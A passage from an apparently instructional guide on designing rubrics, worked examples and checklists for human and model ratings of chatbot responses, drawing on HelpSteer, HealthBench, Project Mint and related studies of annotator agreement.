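The rating levels differ mainly in words such as "mostly", "small" and "some", which annotators can reasonably interpret differently. For the prompt "What are the capital, currency and official language of Brazil?", Response C correctly answers Brasília, the real and Portuguese, but adds that Brasília replaced Rio de Janeiro as the capital in 1961, when the correct year is 1960. Response D correctly names the capital and currency but omits the language.

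C can't get a 4, because it contains a false statement. A strict annotator would give it a 2, since level 3 allows nothing misleading or invented, but another might decide that one wrong date in an aside still counts as "mostly accurate" and give it a 3. D gets a 3 if one missing answer out of three is "a small amount", and a 2 if it isn't. So either response could get a 2 or a 3, and the rating wouldn't show whether the problem was a false statement or a missing answer.

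Splitting the criterion in two and replacing the vague words with things to look for gives:

> First list what the prompt asks for. Then rate accuracy, ignoring anything left out. Give 3 if nothing in the response is false, 2 if something is false but not in an answer to anything on your list, 1 if some answers to items on your list are false and others are true, and 0 if every answer is false. Next rate completeness, counting an answer even if it is wrong. Give 3 if the response answers everything on your list, 2 if it answers more than half but not all, 1 if it answers half or less, and 0 if it answers nothing.

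| Response | Correctness, before | Accuracy, after | Completeness, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| C: everything answered, wrong date in an aside | 2 or 3 | 2 | 3 |
| D: nothing false, language missing | 2 or 3 | 3 | 2 |

The new ratings are easier to predict, and they show what is wrong with each response. But nobody has tested this wording on annotators, and it has flaws. A response with ten false asides gets the same 2 as a response with one. Every item on the list counts equally, even if the user mainly cares about one of them. And a request for a poem gives annotators little to list, so creative tasks would need another version.

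NVIDIA made a smaller fix in its next dataset, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024). It renamed the criterion "Correctness/Completeness" and kept the level descriptions, but added checkboxes for incorrect information, irrelevant information and missing key information. An annotator would tick "incorrect information" for C and "missing key information" for D, so the record distinguishes them even if both get a 3. NVIDIA also added checkboxes under coherence for repetition, contradiction and changes of style. Annotators also recorded how confident they were about correctness, with an option for key information they couldn't verify.

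One of the new boxes has two conflicting definitions, an easy drafting error to make. In the overview, annotators tick it when the response fails to address a false premise in the prompt, but in the detailed instructions, they tick it when the prompt has a false premise. A response that corrects the user's mistake would therefore get a tick under the detailed instructions but not under the overview.

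Some evidence suggests that observable features help annotators agree. Hosking and colleagues measured agreement on each type of error with Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance agreement differently from kappa. Agreement was 0.94 for refusals, which are easy to spot, and 0.64 for factual errors, which take effort to check. However, refusals were also rare, and it is easier to agree on something that almost never happens.

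HelpSteer2's kappas are less encouraging. Complexity has the most concrete levels of any criterion, based on how much schooling a reader would need, yet its initial kappa was 0.29, against 0.47 for helpfulness. Concrete levels may still help, because most responses had similar complexity and kappa tends to be low when ratings bunch together. Coherence ratings also bunched together, averaging 3.6 out of 4 in the final data, and coherence had the lowest kappa (0.17). To find out whether new wording helps, a rubric author has to compare the old and new versions on the same responses.

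### The halo effect

Ratings on well-separated criteria can still be correlated because of the halo effect, in which a person's overall impression of something influences their judgement of its individual qualities. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the idea to a 1920 paper by Thorndike. An annotator who likes a response may rate it highly for correctness without checking much.

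HelpSteer's ratings are what we would expect if this happened often. Wang and colleagues found that the four specific criteria together explain 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness, and took this as a sign that they capture most of what makes a response helpful. But correctness alone explains about 72.7% (the square of its 0.8525 correlation with helpfulness), so the other three criteria add only about 0.3 percentage points. Coherence alone would explain about 40%, so nearly all the information it provides about helpfulness is already in the correctness rating.

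These correlations have at least three possible explanations. Correct responses may really be more helpful, annotators may have let their overall impression decide the correctness rating, or the overlapping text may have called for similar ratings. The correlations can't distinguish between these explanations because the same annotator gave a response all five ratings. One annotator might check every claim in a response, find them all true, and rate it 4 for both correctness and helpfulness. Another might enjoy a response, miss a false claim in it, and give it the same two ratings.

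The correlation between correctness and helpfulness rose from HelpSteer to HelpSteer2, where it reached 0.94. Wang and colleagues suggest that factual accuracy mattered more once nearly all responses were coherent. The change in the number of annotators probably contributed too, since HelpSteer had one per response and HelpSteer2 averaged the ratings of at least three. Averaging reduces random error, which raises correlations even if annotators judge exactly as before.

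HelpSteer2's filtering provides a further hint that annotators treated helpfulness and correctness almost as one question. In the final step, the team removed about 10% of samples because annotators disagreed too much about *helpfulness*. This necessarily raised kappa for helpfulness, from 0.71 to 0.79. Kappa for correctness also rose, from 0.72 to 0.79, although the filter didn't use correctness ratings. Kappa for complexity and verbosity rose by only about 0.01 each. This result also fits all three explanations.

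To separate them, someone has to change one quality and leave another alone. Hosking and colleagues did roughly this by showing annotators some responses next to the wrong prompt. Such a response is irrelevant, but its facts are as true as before and it contradicts itself no more than before. Annotators correctly marked these responses down for relevance. They also marked them down for factual errors and self-contradiction, even though their instructions told them to judge each error separately and to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that annotators formed a bad first impression and then expected to find errors. (Some annotators may simply have misunderstood, and taken "factually incorrect" to mean the wrong answer.)

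The ratings for repetition, refusal and formatting weren't affected in the same way. Annotators can mostly check these by looking at the page, which is another reason to prefer observable features. A developer can also give different criteria to different annotators, so that an annotator's helpfulness rating can't influence their accuracy rating. Each annotator would still form a first impression, but comparing their ratings would show how much of the correlation depends on one person rating both criteria.

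The low correlations in HelpSteer also need careful interpretation. A correlation measures how well a straight line fits, and the relationship between length and helpfulness probably isn't linear. Hosking and colleagues found that annotators preferred longer responses until repetition became a problem. If very short and very long responses are both unhelpful, length could matter a great deal and still correlate weakly with helpfulness.

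### From separate ratings to a verdict

The rubric's author also has to decide the order of the questions. HelpSteer's guidelines list helpfulness first, and InstructGPT's annotators gave the overall rating before the yes/no items. This order encourages a halo effect, because annotators commit to a verdict first and it can influence their more specific ratings. At Apple, annotators first assess the user's request, then rate each response on its own, and compare the responses last.

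Assessing specific criteria first influences annotators' overall ratings. Hosking and colleagues collected overall ratings from one group of annotators who had just checked for a list of errors and from another group who hadn't seen the list. Overall ratings correlated more strongly with almost every type of error in the first group. This influence is desirable in prescriptive annotation but biases descriptive annotation.

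The rubric also needs a rule for combining the ratings. HelpSteer leaves this to the annotators, who judge helpfulness separately rather than adding up the other ratings. Apple sets minimum requirements, so good style can't make up for a false claim. According to Search Engine Land, its rating software blocks a rating of "highly satisfying" for a response that is not fully truthful, is badly written or too wordy, fails to follow instructions, or is even slightly harmful.

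The gate treats trivial and serious errors alike, at least at the top of the scale. It also creates a correlation between truthfulness and satisfaction ratings that is not evidence of how annotators think. And an annotator who gets the error message can clear it by raising the truthfulness rating instead of lowering the satisfaction rating.

The gate blocks the top rating for both C, which contains a false date, and D, which ignores part of the request, so annotators have to compare the two directly. Apple's guidelines put truthfulness and harmlessness first, so D should probably win. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) lists a different order for NVIDIA's annotators: following instructions, then correctness, then formatting, then clarity. Under that order C probably wins, because it answers all three questions. Two competent annotators could therefore give opposite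 labels to the same pair while following their employers' rubrics exactly.

The last option is to combine the ratings with a formula. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues trained reward models to predict all five ratings, then searched for the weights that gave the best results on RewardBench. The smaller of their two models used weights of 0.65 for helpfulness, 0.8 for correctness, 0.45 for coherence, 0.55 for complexity and −0.4 for verbosity. A formula is consistent and easy to inspect, but it applies the same weights to every prompt. With these weights, harder vocabulary raises a response's score even when the user is a high school student asking about opportunity cost.

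### Scores, comparisons and rankings

Annotators can score each response separately, choose between two responses, or rank several. HelpSteer used separate scores partly because the work grows more slowly with the number of responses. Nine responses need nine scores but 36 pairwise comparisons. Scores also show when both responses in a pair are bad. But a strict annotator may give a 3 where a generous one would give a 4. This matters less in a comparison, where the same person judges both responses.

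A ranking rules out circular preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. But comparisons from the same ranking are not independent. When InstructGPT's reward model was trained on them as separate data points, it overfitted, meaning it learned peculiarities of the training examples.

The formats don't always give the same answer. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had people rate individual responses from 1 to 7 and, independently, choose between pairs of the same responses, with "equal" as an option. They then checked whether the response with the higher rating was also the one people chose. Over 500 pairs, the results were:

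| Ratings imply | People chose "equal" | People chose response 1 | People chose response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tie | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Response 1 is better | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Response 2 is better | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two formats matched on only 40.6% of pairs, but most mismatches were less serious than a reversed preference. On 45% of pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The formats produced opposite winners on 14.2%.

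Ordinary disagreement between annotators may also explain much of the mismatch between the two formats. Bansal and colleagues measured how well one annotator's choice matched the majority of three others, giving half credit if only one side said "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. The same rule applied to the two formats gives 40.6% + 45%/2 ≈ 63%. So switching formats seems to change the answer about as much as switching annotators does.

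HelpSteer2-Preference found much closer agreement between scores and preferences. Annotators scored two responses, then said which was better and by how much. The strength of preference had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores. But the annotators could see both responses and had just scored them, so they may have been trying to keep their answers consistent. The researchers also discarded outlying judgements before averaging.

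NVIDIA's annotators could reject both responses as invalid but could not declare a tie. Wang and colleagues ruled out ties to discourage noncommittal answers and make annotators look for small differences. Among pairs with equal helpfulness scores, 45.5% still had a clear winner after averaging, which the researchers take as evidence that comparisons reveal finer distinctions than a five-point scale.

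Some of that 45.5% must be due to chance. If three annotators each choose at random between "response 1 is slightly better" and "response 2 is slightly better", all three agree a quarter of the time. Some pairs had up to five annotators, and the team kept the three most similar ratings. This makes chance agreement even more likely, because when five people choose at random between two options, at least three always match.

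Forcing annotators to choose the better response works best when several of them judge each pair, because the developer can then use their disagreement to find and remove near-ties. NVIDIA excluded 22% of its samples because the annotators' preferences averaged out to about zero. With only one annotator per pair, the developer can't tell a forced guess from a real preference, so it is safer to let annotators answer "same", as Apple does.

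Rubric designers who ask annotators how strongly they prefer a response need to define the levels of strength as carefully as any other rating levels. In HelpSteer2-Preference, "slightly better" requires the responses to be equally correct and to follow instructions equally well. If they are tied in every other way, the annotator should choose the shorter one. "Much better" applies, among other cases, when one response is correct and the other isn't. Read literally, this makes a flawless response "much better" whether the other response has a single wrong date or is wrong throughout.

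Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that groups of annotators used the same strength scale differently. For general, science and programming prompts, annotators most often rated one response "better" than the other. For prompts in languages other than English, where a different company managed the annotators, preferences clustered around zero. They suggest that the companies trained annotators differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. Neither explanation fits perfectly. The company whose annotators gave the stronger preferences had also supplied the annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference, where preferences clustered around zero, and the programming prompts came from the same source as the multilingual ones.

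Preference strengths are worth collecting only if the training uses them. HelpSteer2-Preference counted a "much better" pair three times as heavily as a "slightly better" one. The reward model scored 92.7 on RewardBench, up from 91.5 when trained on comparisons that recorded only the preferred response. A model trained on the helpfulness scores alone reached 93.0, so neither format was clearly superior. Training on the helpfulness scores first and then the weighted comparisons gave 93.7, which is modest support for collecting both.

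The format of the final evaluation also affects how much a reward model appears to help. Bansal and colleagues used two reward models, one trained on ratings from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the other on its comparisons, to pick the best of 64 responses to each prompt. People then judged the picks against responses from a reference model. When they compared responses directly, the comparison-trained model improved the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained model by 5.3. When they rated responses instead, the gains were about 4 and 5 points, respectively. A developer who trains and evaluates with the same format may therefore overstate the improvement, but can check this inexpensively by evaluating a sample in the other format.

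## Choosing and writing worked examples

Even a careful level description leaves annotators unsure where one rating ends and the next begins. HelpSteer's wording, for instance, allowed either a 2 or a 3 for the Brazil answer with a wrong date in an aside. If the rubric includes that answer as an example rated 2, annotators know how to rate it, and probably how to rate other answers with a small mistake outside the main point. The rubric's author can choose examples that fall on the boundary between two ratings, whereas a definition mostly describes typical cases.

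Essay graders also have to interpret vague criteria. *Rater Training for Scoring Rubrics*, an article about second-language writing, describes a hypothetical novice teacher who has to work out what "adequate range" means and look for it in a composition before rating the content "Good". In *Guidelines for Constructed-Response and Other Performance Assessments*, Baldwin, Fowles and Livingston (2005) advise staff at the testing organisation ETS to give scorers clear sample responses that define the score categories, because this makes scoring more reliable. Yan recommends the same for data labelling in the 2023 guide *How to Write Data Labeling/Annotation Guidelines*, with an explanation next to each example. Yan takes many illustrations from Google's guidelines for people who rate search results, which contain a great many examples but still include 19 requests for annotators to use their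 own judgement.

### Finding and rating candidates

The best candidates for worked examples are responses that annotators have already disagreed about. To find them, a rubric's author can have two or three people rate the same responses using only the rubric's text, then pick the responses that received different but adjacent ratings. Invented examples are a poor substitute at this stage because authors tend to invent cases that their own definitions handle well.

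Next, the author should list the boundaries and check which ones the candidates cover. A criterion with five levels has four boundaries, so HelpSteer's five criteria have 20. Each boundary doesn't need its own example, because each response gets a rating on every criterion. If there isn't time to cover them all, the author should start with the boundaries that caused the most disagreement.

Real responses usually differ in several ways at once, so the author should also edit some of them into pairs that differ in only one way. For example, on the accuracy scale suggested for the Brazil question, a false aside earns a 2 and a false answer to part of the question earns a 1. One response gives the right capital, currency and language but dates the capital's move to 1961. The other gives the correct year, 1960, but names the currency as the peso. Both have one error and are about the same length,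 so annotators can see that the scores differ because of where the error is. The same method works for comparisons. If the author removes the sentence about business from response A in the opportunity cost task and labels the shorter version "slightly better", annotators learn that an accurate but unnecessary sentence is a small fault.

Several experts should then rate the candidates independently, before discussing them. Experts disagree more than one might expect, as the researchers in OpenAI's summary project did until they discussed their comparisons. Suppose three experts each have an 80% chance of giving the intended rating, and any who miss it give the same neighbouring rating. They will be unanimous on 52% of candidates (0.8³ + 0.2³), and about 98% of those ratings will be the intended one.

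But an author who keeps only the candidates that the experts rated unanimously will end up with the easy ones. It is better to have the experts discuss the rest. If one of them can persuade the others with a one-sentence explanation, the response is an excellent example, and the explanation should go beside the rating. If they still disagree, the author has to revise the rubric or accept that the case has no settled answer, and should leave the response out either way.

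A written reason should name the feature that decided the rating and rule out the ratings on either side. A reason such as "good but not perfect" only repeats the rating. For the Brazil response with the wrong year, the reason might be "This is a 2 because the year is false, which rules out a 3, but all three answers are right, which rules out a 1."

### HelpSteer's blue light example

NVIDIA gave its HelpSteer annotators five example prompts, each with two or three rated responses, and Wang and colleagues published one of them. The prompt asks for a two-sentence summary of a short passage about blue light. According to the passage, blue light occurs naturally and has a short wavelength, which doctors associate with a greater risk of eye damage. Computer and television screens typically release more of it than other electronics because they commonly use liquid crystal displays.

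- Response 1 is the passage's opening sentence, copied word for word. It says only that blue light is naturally present in light, including sunlight.
- Response 2 has two sentences. It mentions the risk to eyes, then says that screens release more blue light because of their liquid crystal displays.
- Response 3 also has two sentences. It says that blue light has a short wavelength and comes from natural and artificial sources, then links it to eye damage, "especially from prolonged exposure" to artificial sources such as screens.

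| | Words | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Response 2 | 39 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Response 3 | 41 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Annotators can learn two things from the ratings alone. Response 1 gets the top rating for coherence and the bottom one for helpfulness, and seeing that a useless response can still be perfectly clear can help annotators avoid the halo effect. It also gets only a 1 for correctness, although it contains nothing false, so omissions must count heavily against a response on that criterion.

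The ratings don't show why Response 1 scored 0 for helpfulness. It has one sentence instead of two, copies instead of summarising, and omits the eye damage and the screens. An annotator who later sees a good one-sentence summary can't tell whether it deserves a 0, a 3 or something in between. The example also has responses on both sides of only three of the 20 boundaries between scores (two for complexity and one for verbosity), and every response scores 4 for coherence. The other four prompts may have filled some of these gaps.

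Wang and colleagues published no reasons with the ratings. These are reasons they could have given, based on their level descriptions:

| Rating | Possible reason |
|---|---|
| Response 1, helpfulness 0 | Not 1, because a copied opening sentence does none of the work of summarising. The user would still have to read the passage. |
| Response 1, correctness 1 | Not 0, because the sentence is true. Not 2, because it leaves out nearly everything that matters. |
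| Response 1, coherence 4 | The sentence is clear. Ignore what is missing, which counts under correctness. |
| Response 2, helpfulness and correctness 4 | It has two sentences, as requested, and the passage supports both. It omits the short wavelength, but the main point is clear without it. |
| Response 2, complexity 3 | Not 2, because "liquid crystal displays" is a technical term. |
| Response 3, complexity 2 | Not 1, because "wavelength" and "emitted" need more than basic schooling. Not 3, because it has no specialist terms. |
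| Responses 2 and 3, verbosity 2 | Each uses two full sentences, the length the user asked for. |

The reason given for Response 2's complexity rating is weak. Level 3 is for responses that an average adult who doesn't work or study in the area could not have written, but anyone summarising this passage could copy the term from it. The author would have to decide whether complexity depends on the vocabulary or on who could have written the text.

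Response 3's correctness rating of 4 conflicts with the level descriptions. The passage doesn't mention prolonged exposure, and it compares screens with other electronics, not with the sun. Levels 3 and 4 rule out invented information, while level 2 allows minor inventions, so a strict reader would give the response a 2. Perhaps the example's writer thought the addition too small to matter. Any annotators who followed this example would have accepted similar additions, and agreement statistics would not have revealed the shared mistake. A writer who had to give a reason for the rating would probably have noticed the conflict.

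To repair the example, the author could lower that rating to 2 and add two responses that separate the possible explanations for Response 1's 0:

- *One sentence, complete:* "Blue light occurs naturally but may damage eyes, and computer and television screens release more of it than most other electronics." Helpfulness 3, because it covers the main points but ignores the request for two sentences.
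- *Two sentences, copied:* the first two sentences of the passage. Helpfulness 0, because it has the right number of sentences but still leaves out the eye damage and the screens.

Another developer might choose to penalize a response more heavily for having the wrong number of sentences, but annotators would still know which choice the developer had made.

### Negative examples and Project Mint

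A developer who wants to remove a specific habit can also show annotators examples of it. Business Insider's *Is your chatbot judging you?* (2025) describes leaked documents from a Google project codenamed Mint, which Scale AI's freelance platform Outlier ran. Annotators received lists of "preachy" sample replies to avoid. The documents define a preachy reply as one that nudges users to change their point of view, assumes they have bad intentions, judges them, or promotes an opinion they didn't ask for. Annotators rated responses on a scale with the preachiest at the bottom.

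In one sample, a user asks whether it is worse to be homeless or to get the wrong sandwich, and the preachy reply says the comparison is inappropriate. An annotator working only from the definition could miss that this is preachy, because the reply criticises the question without mentioning the person who asked it. The example shows annotators that scolding someone's question counts as judging them.

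The Mint documents also list typical phrasing, such as "It is important to remember" and "I urge you to". Annotators can spot these phrases quickly, but they may start looking for the words instead of the attitude. An author can guard against this by putting acceptable replies next to the bad ones, including some with a listed phrase, and by adding preachy replies without one. These replies are invented for illustration:

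| Question | Reply | Listed phrase? | Preachy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homelessness or the wrong sandwich? | "Homelessness is far worse. It threatens your health and safety, while a wrong sandwich spoils one lunch." | No | No |
| Homelessness or the wrong sandwich? | "Perhaps ask yourself why you would compare those two things." | No | Yes |
| How do I clean a toaster? | "It is important to remember to unplug it first." | Yes | No |

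Positive examples also show annotators what should replace the fault. Malihe Alikhani, an AI researcher at Northeastern University, told Business Insider that chatbots designed not to sound judgemental can come across as supportive but emotionally flat. Annotators whose examples show only preachy replies have no reason to mark down a bland one. Even replies a developer approves of need checking, since Business Insider found that one reply labelled "neutral" in the Mint documents still made a judgement call.

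### Evidence that examples help

The closest experiment to a test of worked examples used a different task. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked people on Mechanical Turk whether a person or a machine had written a text. The texts were stories, news articles and recipes, half by people and half by GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. Each participant judged five texts. The researchers compared participants who had no training with three other groups:

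- The *instructions* group read a list of features worth checking, such as repetition and factual errors, and of features likely to mislead, such as spelling and style.
- The *examples* group did three practice rounds, and saw the right answer and a short explanation after each guess.
- The *paired examples* group saw the same three texts, each next to a text from the other source with the same opening, and guessed which one the machine had written. They then saw the same explanations.

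Each group had 390 participants, 130 each for stories, news and recipes. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which they calculated separately for each type of text.

| Training | Pay per participant | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.25 | 50% | 0.00 to 0.05 |
| Instructions | $1.25 | 52% | 0.05 to 0.11 |
| Examples | $1.75 | 55% | 0.05 to 0.06 |
| Paired examples | $2.25 | 53% | 0.06 to 0.08 |

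Only the examples group did significantly better than the untrained group, and its gain wasn't significant for any single type of text. The gain was largest for stories (about nine percentage points) and smallest for news (about two). Three explained examples raised the cost by 40% and accuracy by five percentage points, but annotators still hardly agreed with each other.

The examples had a clearer effect on what people paid attention to. Clark and colleagues classified 150 reasons from untrained participants and 150 from the examples group. The share about content, rather than form or what machines can do, rose from 25% to 50%. This is encouraging for helpfulness rubrics, which often have to draw annotators' attention away from surface polish. But confidence rose more than accuracy. Participants in the examples group said "definitely" 65% of the time, up from 50%, so a developer shouldn't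 take annotators' confidence after training as a sign that the training worked.

These results may understate how much examples can help annotators apply a rubric. Participants in this experiment had to identify who wrote a text, and the text may have contained no usable sign of who wrote it. A rubric's author decides the right rating, so an example can communicate that decision directly. The result for paired examples is also weak evidence about the edited pairs recommended above, because the two texts in each pair shared an opening but could differ in everything after it, and participants practised choosing between two texts when their real task was to judge one at a time.

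Research on grading students' work is closer in one respect, because graders also apply someone else's standard. Jeong (2015) reports that most studies find that rubrics make raters more consistent, and cites Jonsson and Svingby's 2007 review of scoring rubrics among them. Jeong also notes a concern that a rubric alone doesn't guarantee reliable or valid scores, and that more researchers now stress training in how to use one. This supports using a rubric and training people with it more than any particular way of choosing examples. Teachers also usually grade many answers to the same assignment, so a sample essay can closely resemble the next one they read, while annotators who judge helpfulness may get unrelated requests in a row, such as a tax question and then a poem.

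Examples can also do harm. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) studied 14 datasets of questions that crowdworkers wrote to test language models. The workers' instructions contained about eight examples on average. On average, the most common word pattern in a dataset's examples appeared in 72.7% of those examples and 60.5% of the questions workers wrote. In one dataset about how long events last, all three examples used "how long", and so did 87.6% of the test questions.

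The pattern might just be the natural way to ask about duration, so Parmar and colleagues also ran an experiment in which ten graduate students wrote questions for two of the tasks, with and without examples in the instructions. "How long" appeared in 68% of duration questions when the instructions had examples and 38% when they didn't. For the other task, "What is the name" appeared in 32% of questions with examples and 8% without. The experiment is tiny, but the differences are large and agree with the pattern across the datasets.

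Raters don't write the text, so they can't copy wording this way, but they could still pick up a shortcut. In the blue light example, someone who gave a 4 for helpfulness to anything over 20 words would match all three ratings. Parmar and colleagues don't test whether raters do this, so the risk for helpfulness ratings is plausible but unmeasured.

They suggest showing each worker a different random sample from a large pool of examples. This makes sense when the goal is variety, but it needs adapting for a rubric, because annotators who see different examples may put the boundaries in different places. A rubric author could show everyone the same examples for the boundaries and vary only the additional ones.

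### Checking the examples before use

To find worked examples that are too easy, an author can give a few people the rubric's text and the example responses, but hide the ratings. If everyone gives an example the intended rating, it adds little. The author may want to keep one or two easy examples to show the ends of the scale, but most of the set should be responses that some of these readers rate incorrectly.

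Examples with the same rating may also share a length or topic, which annotators can mistake for the reason for the rating. To check for this, the rubric writer can list each example's word count, topic, format and rating, then try to predict the ratings from the other columns. If length alone predicts them, the writer can add a long response with a low rating and a short one with a high rating. If every low-rated example is about medicine, the writer can add a good medical answer. The writer should repeat the check on the first batch of real ratings. If ratings follow length more closely among annotators who saw the examples than among those who used only the rubric text, the examples are the likely cause.

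Worked examples can contradict the rubric's text. To catch this, someone who didn't choose the ratings can look for the words in the level description that justify each one. This check would have caught Response 3's rating for correctness. Contradictions can also appear later, when someone revises a definition and forgets the examples. Recording which definition each example illustrates makes it easy to find the ones to recheck.

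Worked examples should not reappear in the test that many developers give annotators before they start work. HelpSteer's training course, for instance, ended with a test on 35 responses. Suppose ten of the 35 in such a test had also been worked examples. An annotator who gives the intended rating 70% of the time on new responses, and remembers all ten examples, would score about 79% and pass a test with a 75% pass mark without being good enough. To prevent this, the rubric's author should divide the prompts between examples and test before writing any explanations, and keep all the responses to a prompt on the same side. Otherwise an annotator who has read the explanation for one response could meet another response to the same prompt in the test and already know what a good answer has to include. A search for near-identical prompts will catch copies that differ by only a few words.

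## General rubrics and criteria written for each prompt

To use the accuracy and completeness scales suggested for the Brazil question, annotators first list what the user asked for. This is easy if the prompt is a request for three facts, but if it is a request for medical advice, annotators may not know what belongs on the list, and two of them may write different lists. An expert can instead write the list once, as a set of yes/no criteria specific to that prompt.

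The big advantage of a general rubric over these checklists is that it works for prompts nobody has seen yet. A developer with 30,000 prompts needs either one general rubric or 30,000 checklists, and checklists take time to write and apply.

### One meal plan scored two ways

Suppose a user writes: "Plan a week of meals for my father. He has type 2 diabetes, takes insulin and is allergic to nuts." Response E lists 21 varied meals under neat headings and ends with a shopping list. It has no carbohydrate figures and doesn't mention insulin. Response F lists 21 plainer meals in a dense block of text. It gives the carbohydrates in each meal and warns that a new diet may change how much insulin he needs, so he should ask his doctor first. Neither response includes nuts.

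A general rubric might use the accuracy and completeness scales from the Brazil example and add a similar one for clarity:

| General criterion (0 to 3) | E | F |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 3 | 3 |
| Completeness | 3 | 3 |
| Clarity | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 9 | 8 |

E wins, and no change of weights could make F win, because E does at least as well on every criterion.

The checklist below uses the weights from *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones, and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. The criteria are invented for illustration, and a real set would need a dietitian or physician.

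| Prompt-specific criterion | Weight | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives breakfast, lunch and dinner for all seven days | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Contains no nuts | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Warns that the diet may affect his insulin dose and suggests asking a doctor | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Avoids telling him to change his insulin without medical advice | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Gives the carbohydrate content of each meal | 0.7 | No | Yes |
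| Includes a shopping list | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Total | 4.9 | 3.2 (65%) | 4.6 (94%) |

Now F wins easily. An annotator who knew about insulin might have preferred F anyway, but the general rubric gave the others no reason to look for a warning the user hadn't asked for. The checklist gives every annotator the expert's knowledge. But it has no item for clarity, so an almost unreadable plan could get full marks, and it gives no credit for any other quality its author forgot to list.

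### Adding up points and penalties

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) tests models on 5,000 health conversations, using criteria that physicians wrote for each one. Dhole (2026) describes the scoring in *RubricRAG*. Each criterion carries a whole number of points, positive for something a good response should do and negative for a failure such as unsafe instructions or a missed warning sign. The grader decides which criteria the response meets, adds up their points, including the negative ones, and divides the sum by the total positive points across all criteria.

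Gunjal and colleagues instead worded pitfalls positively, so that a response earns points by avoiding them. Refusals therefore earn points too. On the checklist above, "Sorry, I can't help with meal plans" scores 1.9 out of 4.9, or 39%, because it doesn't include nuts or give bad advice about insulin. If the checklist's author turns those two criteria into penalties, the refusal scores 0, E scores 43% and F scores 90%.

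The change keeps the responses in the same order, because it subtracts 1.9 points from every response's score and divides the result by 3.0 instead of 4.9. An author who only wants to know which of two responses scores higher can use either version. The choice matters when someone averages scores over many prompts, because without the change, bad responses would score too high on prompts with many pitfalls.

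Weights also settle conflicts between criteria, such as E's shopping list against F's insulin warning. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) argues that better reasoning by the judge can't make up for a missing trade-off rule. But adding up weights lets several minor criteria outweigh a major one. For example, four optional extras are together worth 1.2, more than the insulin warning.

One remedy is to give a bonus to responses that meet every criterion. *ARISE-RL* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) combines this bonus with the share of criteria met. If each part counts for half, a response that meets nine criteria out of ten scores 0.45 and one that meets all ten scores 1. Another remedy is to show the judge the checklist and ask for a single overall rating. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results this way, with a language model as the judge. They found that adding up the criterion scores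 by a fixed formula was more brittle, though easier to interpret.

### Who writes the criteria, and who checks them

Even physicians often disagree about whether a response meets a yes/no criterion. HealthBench includes 34 "consensus criteria" that apply to many prompts. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 physician judgements on these criteria, made by 186 of the project's 262 physicians. Each case was one response judged on one criterion, usually by two physicians, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

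That sounds like good agreement, but 77% of the judgements were "met", so chance agreement is about 65% and kappa only about 0.36, lower than for InstructGPT's comparisons. (Borgohain and Mariathas also cite HealthBench's own range for agreement between physicians, 55% to 75%, which probably uses a different measure.)

Rewriting the worst criteria might not reduce disagreement much. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the choice of criterion explained 15.8% of the variation in whether responses passed, but only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Criteria that called for value judgements caused slightly more disagreement than factual or procedural ones, while a criterion's length made no significant difference. These results cover only the shared criteria, but criteria written for a single prompt can be more concrete, and physicians might agree on them more often.

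Physicians' time is expensive, so several teams have had language models write the criteria. Gunjal and colleagues gave a model each prompt with a reference answer, and it wrote 7 to 20 criteria. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, used published papers to train models to plan research. A model read each paper, described the problem its researchers had faced, and wrote 15 criteria for a good plan. A second model cut these to ten after checking for overlap and whether each criterion tested something important, could be failed by a plausible plan, and could be applied without ambiguity. Machine learning experts later rated 84% of the criteria as at least likely to be necessary for a good plan.

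Human authors can use the same checks. E and F both pass the same three of the six meal plan criteria, so those three don't distinguish them. The author might drop the criterion about covering all seven days if nearly every response passes it, but should keep the one about nuts, because a failure would be dangerous.

The material that a model works from makes a large difference. Gunjal and colleagues trained models on HealthBench prompts with several kinds of scoring, then tested them on 1,000 others:

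| How an AI judge scored responses in training | Test score |
|---|---|
| One rating, no criteria or reference answer | 23.9% |
| One rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written criteria, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written criteria | 34.8% |
| AI-written criteria based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer on its own helped about as much as criteria written without one, and criteria based on a reference answer did about four points better than either. Dhole likewise found that a model's criteria matched the physicians' poorly when it had no examples, and better when it first saw physicians' criteria for similar prompts. An author who has a good answer, or good criteria for a related prompt, should give it to whoever drafts the checklist.

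Annotators shouldn't each write their own checklist, because this adds another source of disagreement. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026), three annotators who had graded business students each wrote checklists for the same ten answers to business cases. Although all three could read the instructor's solution, they often gave the same answer different scores. Their checklists had 10.7 criteria on average, and any two differed by an average of 3.6.

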